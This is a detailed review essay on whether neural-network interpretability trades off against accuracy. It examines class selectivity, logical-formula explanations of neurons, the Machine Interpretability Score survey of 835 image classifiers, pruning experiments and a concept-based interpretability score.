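If networks can do without most of their class selectivity, it is puzzling that they learn it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity throughout the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Deleting selective units from the early and middle layers did more harm in the first epochs than later, but deleting random units did more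 harm than deleting selective ones throughout training.

They then applied a penalty much stronger than Leavitt and Morcos had found networks could tolerate, restricting it to the early and middle layers. The timing made a large difference:

| When the strong penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| From the start, and kept on | large loss, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1 or later, and kept on | little effect |
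| For the first four epochs only | early loss, recovered by about epoch 20 |

The last row of the table shows that a network can still catch up after its selectivity is suppressed in the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is critical in that epoch, but their results fit a weaker claim, that the network needs some time without strong suppression, whether at the start or later. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs lowered accuracy at every strength they tried.

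Given this work, the selective units in the early layers of a finished network may be left over from a stage when they were useful, so their unimportance at the end of training doesn't show that they never helped. Comparing selectivity and accuracy at different points in one training run could also be misleading. After the first epoch, accuracy rises while selectivity in the early and middle layers falls, which would give a negative correlation even if selectivity had helped the network get started.

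Ranadive and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural distortions of images, while higher selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors).

### Class selectivity as an interpretability score

These experiments bear on interpretability only if class-selective units are easier to understand, and the selectivity index can underrate or overrate how easy a unit is to understand. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. A unit that outputs 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle would be very easy to understand. But if one animal class is taken as the unit's highest-scoring class, its average output over the other nine is 5/9, so its selectivity is only (1 − 0.56)/(1 + 0.56), or about 0.29, compared with an average of 0.22 for units in an ordinary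 ResNet20.

The index can also make the opposite error, because it uses averages. Leavitt and Morcos describe a hypothetical unit that responds to ten images of cats and to nothing else. It gets a perfect score of 1, even though it misses 990 of the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several selectivity measures on units in AlexNet and found that this index gave misleadingly high estimates. The most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

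Other kinds of selectivity may behave differently. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Jumpei Ukita in which deleting units tuned to edge orientation did more harm than deleting less tuned ones. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that very small networks could have more units that were each devoted to a single feature, with no loss of performance, as long as each input contained few features. Leavitt and Morcos showed that image classifiers need little class selectivity in single units, but they did not test whether people found the less selective networks harder to understand.

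Selectivity also changes with model size, but not in the same way for all neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion. They identified neurons that have a close counterpart in another, independently trained model. The number of these shared neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many shared ones. The shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain less selective. A study of the clearest neurons in each model could therefore find that interpretability rises with size, while one that averages over all neurons might not.

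## Neurons explained by logical formulas: opposite results for images and text

Network Dissection gives each unit only one label, so a unit that responds to many kinds of sports field may count only as a "bullring" detector. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas instead searched for a logical formula that describes each unit, such as "bullring OR pitch OR tennis court". They scored the formulas by IoU and compared the scores with accuracy. An image classifier tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated well-explained units, but a network that compares sentences tended to be less accurate on such inputs.

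### Searching for a formula

The formulas join Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labelled "water" or "river" but not "blue". Like a single concept, a formula picks out a region of each image, so one can compute the IoU between that region and the unit's mask.

There are far too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a shortcut called beam search:

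1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat step 2 until they reach the maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier already trained on Places365 scenes. For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best three-concept formula scored 0.12 and the best ten-concept formula scored 0.17. The longest formula covers pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, but excludes football fields and railings. Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

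Part of this rise is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still return a short one if nothing longer scores better. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. In their tests on ResNet-18, formulas with three concepts had a mean IoU of 0.08, compared with 0.05 for single concepts, but covered only slightly more of the units' strongest activity (15% compared with 14%). Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recommend scoring an explanation on data that was not used to find it, whereas Mu and Andreas used the same images for both steps.

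A high IoU also doesn't guarantee that a unit is readable. When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand, they judged that 69% detected something meaningful and 31% were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful units detected a visual pattern that Broden has no label for. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails.

The paper's appendix lists the first 40 units with their IoU scores and the researchers' verdicts. Averaging these scores for formulas with three concepts gives about 0.10 for the 15 units whose concepts have an obvious theme. The average is about 0.07 for both the 13 polysemantic units and the 12 units that detect a recognisable pattern without a matching set of labels. So IoU seems to depend more on whether Broden has the right labels than on whether a person can make sense of the unit.

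### Accuracy when a unit is active

The figure that Mu and Andreas compared with IoU is the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activate a unit:

accuracy for unit n = correct answers on inputs that activate n / all inputs that activate n

If 200 images activate a unit and the network classifies 130 of them correctly, the unit's figure is 65%. The correlation between this figure and IoU is then calculated across the units of one network.

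The second network performs natural language inference. It takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it or doing neither. Its training data, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), contains 570,000 such pairs. Mu and Andreas examined the last hidden layer using 10,000 validation pairs and kept only the units active on at least 500 of them. Their concepts were the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech such as "noun", and the number of words the two sentences share.

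| | Image classifier | Sentence-pair classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units compared | 512 | about 80 of 1,024 (estimated from the p-value) |
| Concepts | scenes, objects, parts, colours | words, parts of speech, word overlap |
| When a unit counts as active | top 0.5% of its outputs | any output above zero |
| Maximum concepts per formula | 10 | 3 |
| Range of accuracy across units | roughly 40% to 80% | roughly 76% to 88% |
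| Pearson's r | 0.31 | −0.60 |

IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between the image units and 36% between the text units. Formula length changes the strength of both correlations but not their signs. In Mu and Andreas's plots, the image correlation rises from roughly 0.23 with short formulas to about 0.3 with long ones. The text correlation is strongest with short formulas, at around −0.65, and weakens towards −0.5 as the formulas get longer.

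Both correlations compare units within one network, so neither shows that interpretable units help or harm performance. A unit that responds to kitchens will have a high accuracy figure if kitchens are easy to classify, even if the later layers don't use it. Mu and Andreas caution against treating their formulas as causal proof, and they leave open whether training a network to have more interpretable units would improve its performance.

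### Readable units that detect shortcuts

Mu and Andreas explain the opposite signs by the concepts available in each case. The image concepts are things that people considered relevant to recognising scenes, so a unit that matches them is probably useful. The text concepts are much too simple for the task, because checking which words appear isn't enough to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Mu and Andreas argue that a text unit well described by a simple formula is probably relying on a shortcut, a pattern that often gives the right answer in this dataset for the wrong reason.

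Their example is unit 870, which they call gender-sensitive. It is active mainly when the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis doesn't, and it pushes the network towards answering "contradiction". This gives the right answer when the premise describes a man working with flowers and the hypothesis describes women doing so. But the unit's formula would also apply to the premise "A man is riding a horse" and the hypothesis "A person is riding an animal", which follows from the premise. Because people can easily understand what this unit detects, they can see that it is unreliable.

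Mu and Andreas used the formulas to find inputs that would fool the network. Unit 39 responds to the word "nobody" in the hypothesis and also favours "contradiction". They took a premise about three women preparing a meal and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The right answer became "neither", because the premise does not rule out other cooks, but the network answered "contradiction".

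Readable image units can detect shortcuts too, despite the positive correlation for images. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, ResNet-18 changed its answer to "grotto". So did two of the three other networks they tried, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the training photographs. These examples are better evidence of what the networks rely on than the correlations are, because the researchers changed the input and saw the answer change. But they didn't change the units themselves, so other units may have contributed to the errors.

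### Do shortcuts explain the negative correlation?

One difficulty with the shortcut explanation is that Mu and Andreas measured the correlation of −0.60 on ordinary SNLI pairs, where shortcuts usually work. Mu's talk on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* cites a 2018 experiment by Poliak and colleagues in which a network that saw only the hypothesis was right 69% of the time. A network that saw both sentences reached 78%, and guessing would give 33%. Shortcuts fail badly on datasets designed to defeat them, and the talk gives one case in which accuracy fell from 78% to below 10%. Units that detect shortcuts could still do worse than the others on ordinary pairs, but the shortcut explanation doesn't show why they should.

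The scores of individual text units also cast doubt on the idea that shortcuts produced the negative correlation. If they did, the units that detect shortcuts should have high IoUs. The "nobody" unit does, at 0.465, but the gender-sensitive unit scores only 0.123 and a unit that detects high word overlap scores 0.118. The highest score among the paper's examples is 0.586, for unit 473, which Mu and Andreas describe as "unclear". Its formula requires that the premise contain a noun and that the hypothesis not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which must be true of nearly every pair. Several other high-scoring formulas also amount to "the premise contains a noun", with a few exceptions.

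A vague formula can score this well because text units count as active whenever their output is above zero. Take a formula that is true of all 10,000 pairs:

| Text unit (invented) | Pairs that activate it | Overlap | Union | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Often active | 6,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 0.60 |
| Rarely active | 600 | 600 | 10,000 | 0.06 |

The formula contains no information about either unit, but it scores ten times higher for the unit that is active more often. This cannot happen with the image units, because each is active on exactly 0.5% of positions, so the same formula would always score 0.005.

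The negative correlation could therefore come from how often units are active. A unit that is active on most pairs will have an accuracy close to the network's overall accuracy, while a rarely active unit can be far above or below it. If the rarely active units mostly respond to easy pairs, such as obvious contradictions, they will have low IoU and high accuracy, and the correlation will be negative even if shortcuts have no effect. Mu and Andreas do not report how often each unit is active, so this is a conjecture, but it fits the examples at least as well as their own explanation.

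La Rosa and colleagues found a similar effect in images. They divided each unit's outputs above zero into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. The lowest range had the largest mean IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. But the formulas for low outputs were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and untrained networks produced the same kind of formula. In these cases a high IoU shows only that the unit's activity and common colours both cover large areas.

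Despite these findings, IoU can still be a reasonable way to choose between explanations of the same unit. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by removing some of a correct concept's labels or adding wrong ones, and IoU was one of only five that reliably fell in both cases. But they tested different explanations for one unit, and the correlation with accuracy depends on comparing scores between units. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describe image units in free text instead of formulas. They choose the description by pointwise mutual information, which gives lower scores to descriptions that would fit most images.

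### Other limits of the comparison

The image correlation also has an alternative explanation. Broden's concepts include names of scenes, such as "corridor" and "airport terminal", which are also classes the network can predict. La Rosa and colleagues report that most of the single-concept labels in their ResNet-18 tests were scene names. A unit with a high IoU may therefore have nearly identified the right class, which would explain why the network tends to be accurate when the unit is active. Some scenes may also be so distinctive that they are easy both to classify and to match with a formula. For instance, unit 3 responds to auditoriums and cinemas and has an IoU of 0.230, more than twice the average.

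As with Broden, a text unit may score low only because the list of concepts lacks the right words, for example if the unit detects something closer to real inference. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) notes more generally that language models may learn concepts that people have not defined. So the text result is about units that match simple word patterns.

Treating this network as typical of those that process text would also be a mistake. Mu and Andreas chose natural language inference partly because researchers already knew that networks trained on it use shortcuts, and an anonymous reviewer of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* called the task a problematic representative of text processing.

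Beam search's errors are probably too small to matter. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a method that always finds the best formula of a given length, and compared it with beam search on three image networks. Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. But in the affected ResNet-18 units, the better formula raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077. They did not test the text network, where their method would be slower.

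The choice of activation range has a much larger effect on which units seem readable. Looking only at the strongest outputs, Mu and Andreas found 31% of image units to be polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic if its formulas for the five ranges were unrelated, and the share rose to about 85%. Both figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of which concepts are related.

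Two further measurements would help decide between the explanations for text. Comparing only units that are active equally often would show whether the negative correlation depends on how often units are active. Researchers could also repeat the comparison on sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts fail. If Mu and Andreas are right, accuracy should fall most on the pairs that activate well-explained units.

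## Scoring the units of 835 image classifiers

A unit can only get a high IoU if someone has already labelled the right concept. The two-image test avoids this by showing people what activates a unit and asking them to recognise another example. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gave people this test for nine image classifiers and found that none was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, a design from 2014. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) then replaced the people with a program and scored the units of 835 classifiers. More accurate classifiers tended to score slightly lower. But this correlation comes from pooling many different designs, and in a later experiment networks that did no better than chance still scored highly.

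### The two-image test

A participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating group. For example, if that group shows zebras and striped awnings, and the new photographs show a striped shirt and a lake, the answer is the shirt. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced the test in 2021 to compare ways of explaining units, and Zimmermann and colleagues used it to compare networks.

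The experiment had two versions. In the natural version, the reference images were photographs from ImageNet. In the synthetic version, a program made them by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise or lower the unit's output. The nine networks had from 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B), and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of them passed the quality checks.

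With natural images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and their scores did not depend on the network's accuracy. With synthetic images they did worse, and their scores fell as accuracy rose. People scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on GoogLeNet, although most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

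The decline with synthetic images is weak evidence of a trade-off. Earlier researchers developed the image-making method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues retuned its most important settings for each unit but could not revisit every choice. They also made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, which leaves seven networks. With synthetic images, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks scored well above an ordinary ResNet-50, so the score may depend on how well the method works on a network as much as on what the network's units detect. GoogLeNet had another possible advantage in both versions. Its test units came only from the ends of its blocks of layers, while those of other convolutional networks came from a wider range of layers.

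The 80% figure also makes the units look easier to understand than they are. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the test with new photographs that activated each unit slightly less, at the 99th percentile of its outputs instead of the very top. People did far worse, and with synthetic images they were close to guessing. Units that were easy in the first test were not always easy in the harder one. People could often recognise what activates a unit most, but they had a much poorer idea of how it responds to other images.

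### Replacing the people with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would have cost about $25,000. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) estimates the result without them:

1. Run every ImageNet training image through the network and record the unit's output, averaged over the image.
2. Take the 200 images with the highest outputs and the 200 with the lowest. At each end, keep the 180 most extreme as reference images and use the other 20 as new images. This gives 20 tasks of the same form as the human test.
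3. In each task, measure how similar each new image is to each reference image, and average the results over each group of nine. The similarities come from DreamSim, a program that other researchers trained to match human judgements of which images look alike.
4. Convert these averages into a probability of choosing correctly.
5. Average the probability over the 20 tasks.

Write q⁺ and q⁻ for the new images that activate the unit strongly and weakly, E⁺ and E⁻ for the two groups of reference images, and s(q, E) for the average similarity between an image and a group. Then:

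Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

MIS = average of p over the 20 tasks

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) = 0.5, p is 0.5 if the new images are equally similar to both groups. The constant α controls how quickly p rises as the difference between the similarities grows. It is the only setting that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human answers, using 5% of the units from the human study.

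Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to E⁺ and 0.30 to E⁻, while q⁻ scores 0.28 and 0.40. Then Δ⁺ is 0.20, Δ⁻ is −0.12 and the difference between them is 0.32. The paper gives α as 0.16, but DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could not raise p above about 0.65. Some units have an MIS of 0.99, so the researchers presumably divided by 0.16. Dividing 0.32 by 0.16 gives a p of σ(2), or about 0.88.

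### How well MIS matches human answers

For individual units, MIS and the human score had a correlation of 0.80. The human scores are noisy because only about 30 people answered for each unit, and the researchers estimate that this noise limits the correlation to about 0.82.

They then used MIS to predict how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS (0.99 on average) and the 42 with the lowest (0.63 and 0.59), and tested them with 236 new participants. People did best on the high-MIS units and worst on the low-MIS units, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between MIS and human performance on the new units was 0.85. This is the best evidence for MIS because they made the predictions before collecting the human responses.

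The correlation across networks was higher still, at 0.98, but it comes from only 14 points, which include harder versions of the test for two of the nine networks. All nine had scored about 80% on the easy version, so most of the spread, from roughly 0.6 to 0.9, probably reflects the difficulty of the test rather than differences between networks. Two older similarity programs also reached 0.98 and 0.99 across networks, although one of them reached only about 0.5 across units. MIS is good at telling readable units from unreadable ones, but the human data provide little evidence on whether it can rank two networks with similar averages.

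### The survey

Zimmermann and colleagues used MIS to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, nearly all from a public library called timm. They estimate that testing these units on people would have cost over a billion dollars. Every network was trained on ImageNet, at least in its final stage of training. The researchers left out each network's first and last layers, as well as units whose output never changes.

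The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and tended to be lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. The paper's text gives a Pearson correlation of −0.5 and a Spearman correlation of −0.55, while its plot gives −0.54 and −0.59. An earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, has the same mismatch. With either Pearson figure, accuracy accounts for less than 30% of the variance in MIS.

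The paper also lists the networks that no other network in the survey beat on both measures. Four of them show how little MIS the best networks gave up:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| A ResNet-50 variant | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small (vision transformer) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

Between GoogLeNet and EVA-02, accuracy rises by more than 16 points and MIS falls by less than 0.02. A network can therefore be much more accurate than GoogLeNet and score almost as well, although above 86% accuracy no network in the list comes close to 0.89. (The list has two apparent misprints, which the table leaves out.)

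### The least readable units

Most of the difference between networks comes from their worst units. The top 5% of units score about 0.95 or more in nearly every network, while the cutoff for the bottom 5% varies from about 0.5 to 0.8. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the full distribution of scores in 15 networks. In most of them, the distribution had a single peak. The five networks with the most varied scores tended to have two peaks, one where other networks have theirs and a smaller one just above 0.5, from units that people could hardly understand.

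A minority like this can lower the average substantially. If a network's readable units average 0.91 and its unreadable ones 0.55, raising the unreadable share from zero to 30% lowers the overall average from 0.91 to 0.80, which covers the survey's whole range of averages. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that a subset of unreadable units can explain most of the differences in average MIS. But the two-hump pattern appeared only in the most varied networks, and they did not report whether more accurate networks have a larger share of unreadable units.

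Some of these units may be unreadable because of how the survey defined a unit. The four networks with the most varied scores all belong to two related families, ResMLP and gMixer, which have layers that mix information between positions in the image. Three of the four examples of hard units come from such layers. An output of such a layer may correspond more to a position than to a visual pattern. If so, there is no reason to expect its top images to look alike.

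### Architecture and age

The survey's correlation could arise even if accuracy and readability don't affect each other. The more accurate networks in the library tend to be newer, larger and trained on more data, and many are vision transformers or include components from them. Any of these differences could lower MIS.

A new design could plausibly have a lower average score just because more of its units are in low-scoring types of layer. Units in linear and convolutional layers had higher average scores than units in normalisation layers. Among the normalisation layers, batch normalisation scored higher than layer normalisation, which transformers normally use. The differences between layer types were small, but the network averages also fall within a small range.

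A layer's depth and width also matter, though less than the paper's main figures suggest. For linear and convolutional layers, the correlation between relative width and MIS was 0.94 when the researchers averaged the layers into five groups, but only 0.26 across individual layers. They found no relationship between the size of the input image and MIS.

The 835 networks are also far from independent, since many are variants of the same design. This would allow comparisons within groups of closely matched networks, like those Jiang and colleagues made. The survey includes 18 versions of the standard ResNet-50 that differ only in their training, but Zimmermann and colleagues don't report a correlation within this group or any other. A later study with a different interpretability score found a positive correlation on similar models, which is another reason to doubt that accuracy itself makes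 networks harder to read.

The survey does not contradict the human study, which found no relationship between natural-image scores and accuracy. The human study tested only nine networks. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.67 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of −0.5 would usually go undetected.

### One training run

Following a single network through training removes the differences in design between models. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed MIS after each one. MIS jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined slowly while accuracy rose. Apart from the first few measurements, MIS and accuracy were strongly negatively correlated.

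The peak, which a ResNet-50 reached after one pass through the training images, is higher than the average of any of the 835 finished networks in the survey, including GoogLeNet. By this measure, the ResNet-50 was more interpretable at that point than all of them.

The researchers suggest that a network improves fastest at first by learning simple detectors that people understand easily, and that more complex ones replace them later in training. A simple detector might respond to blue, because blue in an image makes a fish slightly more likely. To check this explanation, they looked at five units whose scores fell sharply. The units' top images shared an obvious visual feature after the first epoch but were harder to summarise at the end of training. Class selectivity followed a similar course in the early and middle layers of the ResNet-50 that Ranadive and colleagues trained.

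This is one run of one design, and correlations within a single run are easy to find. The suggested mechanism is plausible, but it implies that MIS falls because the units detect more complicated things. People could still learn to understand such units with more examples or a better explanation.

The untrained network scored well above 0.5, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A score of 0.5 is therefore not the right baseline for a network without learnt features, and the true baseline may differ between designs. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) addresses this problem by anchoring its scores to chance.

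### Pruned networks

Pruning removes some of a trained network's weights, usually followed by more training to recover the lost accuracy. It leaves the network's basic design unchanged, and its effect on accuracy can range from none to complete collapse, so it offers another way to test whether interpretability changes with performance.

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50 and examined its units with Network Dissection. In each round they removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. The number of units stayed the same, so the network could still have as many concept detectors as before.

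Accuracy and the number of detectors in the last group of layers both held up until fewer than 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined. This happened in all three networks Frankle and Bau tested, each with different starting weights. Even with 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected some concept, and about 70% of those detected the same one as before. Detectors for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear under extreme pruning. Frankle and Bau suggest that losing them may have lowered accuracy, but a network with too few weights might also become worse at both classifying images and detecting concepts without one causing the other.

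MIS behaved differently in pruned versions of GoogLeNet. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) removed single weights, whole channels or the inputs to channels, and compared networks with and without retraining. Retraining restored accuracy very well. One network with 60% of its weights removed reached 72.3%, slightly above the 72.1% of an unpruned GoogLeNet that had the same extra training. Without retraining, the accuracy of heavily pruned networks fell to about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, but some of them still had a high MIS. Across all the networks, the correlation between MIS and the share of weights removed was 0.092.

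The two experiments differ in more than the score, so we can't conclude from them that concept detectors track accuracy and MIS does not. Frankle and Bau retrained their network after every round of pruning, so they never measured a network that pruning had just broken. Concept detectors might also survive in such a network, because the earlier layers can keep detecting concepts even when the later layers no longer use their output properly. Researchers would have to compute both scores on the same pruned networks to tell whether the scores behave differently.

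The result also depends on the type of network and the kind of score. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, pruned two ResNets and two vision transformers, then measured how much of each heatmap fell on the object in the picture. In the ResNets, these scores stayed level or rose as accuracy fell. In the transformers, they generally fell along with accuracy, though the scores for some kinds of heatmap stayed stable or improved. Light pruning sometimes improved both accuracy and heatmap scores, as it did in ResNet18 with about 15% of its weights removed and in ResNet50 with about 26%. Cassano and colleagues call these points "sweet spots" and note that earlier work on VGG had found them too. They base the overall trends on plots and don't give correlation coefficients.

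### What MIS leaves out

MIS doesn't measure whether a network uses a unit. Von Rad and Seuffert give the example of a network that mainly distinguishes colours, which would classify objects very badly even though anyone could predict which images activate its units. This fits the high score of the ResNet-50 after one epoch and the colour-sensitive units of the untrained network. Colour detectors may also matter less than other readable units. Cassano and colleagues cite a pruning study by Abbasi and colleagues in which filters selective for shape were more critical than those selective for colour.

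MIS can also give low scores to units that are easy to name. Each unit in GoogLeNet's final layer stands for one class, such as a breed of dog, so its meaning is known in advance. Von Rad and Seuffert expected these units to score highly, but they consistently scored low. Units for well-recognised classes did no better than the rest, and in three pruned networks the correlation between a class's accuracy and its unit's MIS was below 0.09. This may be because DreamSim compares how whole images look, and photographs of the same class can look very different. The survey excluded final layers, but units just below them may have the same problem, since average MIS rose through most of a network's depth and then dropped in the last tenth. If more accurate networks have more units that recognise an object across varied photographs, those units would lower the networks' average MIS.

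Like the human test, MIS uses only the images that produce a unit's most extreme outputs, 400 out of more than a million. La Rosa and colleagues found that far more units seem polysemantic when you consider the whole range of their outputs, and MIS would not detect most of this. Zimmermann and colleagues also computed a harder version of MIS from less extreme images. They found much lower average scores but did not report whether these scores correlate with accuracy.

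Finally, the survey scored units rather than features. The units in one ResNet-50 layer had an average MIS of 0.854. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on that layer with ten times as many features as units, the features averaged up to 0.922. Sparse autoencoders brought no clear improvement in a GoogLeNet layer whose units averaged 0.912. Much of the apparent gap in readability between the two layers therefore came from scoring the ResNet-50 layer's units one by one.

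## How much accuracy survives translation into concepts

Zimmermann and colleagues found that more accurate image classifiers had slightly less readable units. *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) scored whole representations instead of units and found the opposite. On its Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS), more accurate networks kept more of their accuracy after translation into concepts. That result is useful for building classifiers on concepts, but it doesn't show that people understand more accurate networks better, because meaningless concepts can preserve accuracy too.

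### Computing the score

The method starts from a concept library, a set of concepts that might matter for the task. Shen and colleagues built four kinds and used each separately:

- Prototype: each concept is a single patch or segment cut from an image in the dataset.
- Cluster: each concept is a group of patches that a standard clustering algorithm finds similar.
- End2End: each concept is again a group of patches, but a training procedure chooses the groups that give the best classification accuracy.
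- Text: each concept is a word or phrase. The language model GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A filter then removes long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to the name of a class.

For ImageNet, the three visual libraries have 200 concepts each and the text library has 4,751. The rest of the procedure is the same for all of them:

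1. Give each concept a direction in the representation. For a visual concept, this is the average of the network's representations of its patches. For a text concept, it is the direction that best reproduces CLIP's ratings of how well the phrase fits each image.
2. Compare an image's representation with every direction, which gives one number per concept.
3. Choose a sparsity s between 0 and 1, and set that share of the numbers to zero, starting with those closest to zero.
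4. Train a new linear classifier on the remaining numbers, leaving the network itself unchanged.
5. Divide its accuracy by that of a linear classifier that uses the full representation. This is the accuracy retention rate (ARR).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at several levels of sparsity, and take the area under the curve of ARR against s.

Write xᵢ for an image's number on concept i, and t for the largest absolute value among the numbers set to zero. Then:

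xᵢ after sparsification = xᵢ · max(|xᵢ| − t, 0)

ARR(s) = accuracy from concepts at sparsity s / accuracy from the full representation

IIS = ∫ ARR(s) ds, for s from 0 to 1

Suppose a library has five concepts and an image's scores on them are 0.9, −0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. At s = 0.6, t is 0.4 and the last three scores become zero. The classifier receives only the other two, which become 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and −0.6 × 0.2 = −0.12.

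The vision transformer ViT-B classifies 80.58% of ImageNet images correctly from its full representation and 78.50% from concepts, a retention rate of 97.42% (78.50/80.58). The larger ViT-L scores 87.99% and 86.85%, a retention rate of 98.70%.

Shen and colleagues introduced sparsity because people cannot follow an explanation with many concepts. But the area under the curve gives little weight to short lists. With the text library, about 475 concepts per image remain at s = 0.9, and only five remain at s = 0.999, the highest level they used. Nine tenths of the area therefore comes from lists of 475 concepts or more. The visual libraries are better, with 20 concepts remaining at s = 0.9, but lists short enough to read still make up only a small part of the score.

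### The correlation with accuracy

Shen and colleagues compared 14 networks from four families: ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin (another kind of vision transformer). On ImageNet, more accurate networks tended to have a higher IIS with all four libraries. The text library gave the same result on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). Smaller checks on textures, skin lesions and video showed the same trend, although on skin lesions IIS hardly differed between ResNets (0.912 to 0.915).

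They present the main comparisons as plots and discuss them without correlation coefficients, but their appendix has enough figures to calculate one for the ResNets on birds:

| Network | Accuracy on birds | IIS | IIS if the best-matching concepts go first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 63.39% | 0.695 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-34 | 64.22% | 0.719 | 0.298 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.01% | 0.766 | 0.340 |
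| ResNet-101 | 67.13% | 0.776 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-152 | 68.00% | 0.780 | 0.354 |

Pearson's r between accuracy and IIS is 0.99. Five networks are very few, but they belong to one family and differ mainly in depth.

The relationship between a network's accuracy and the share it retains is less consistent across families. ViT-B is less accurate on ImageNet than the smallest Swin network (80.58% against 81.46%) but retains more of its accuracy (97.42% against 96.63%). Even within the ViT family, ViT-B and ViT-L differ in more than size. ViT-L had an extra round of pretraining on other data before ImageNet and used images of 512 by 512 pixels, while ViT-B used images of 224 by 224.

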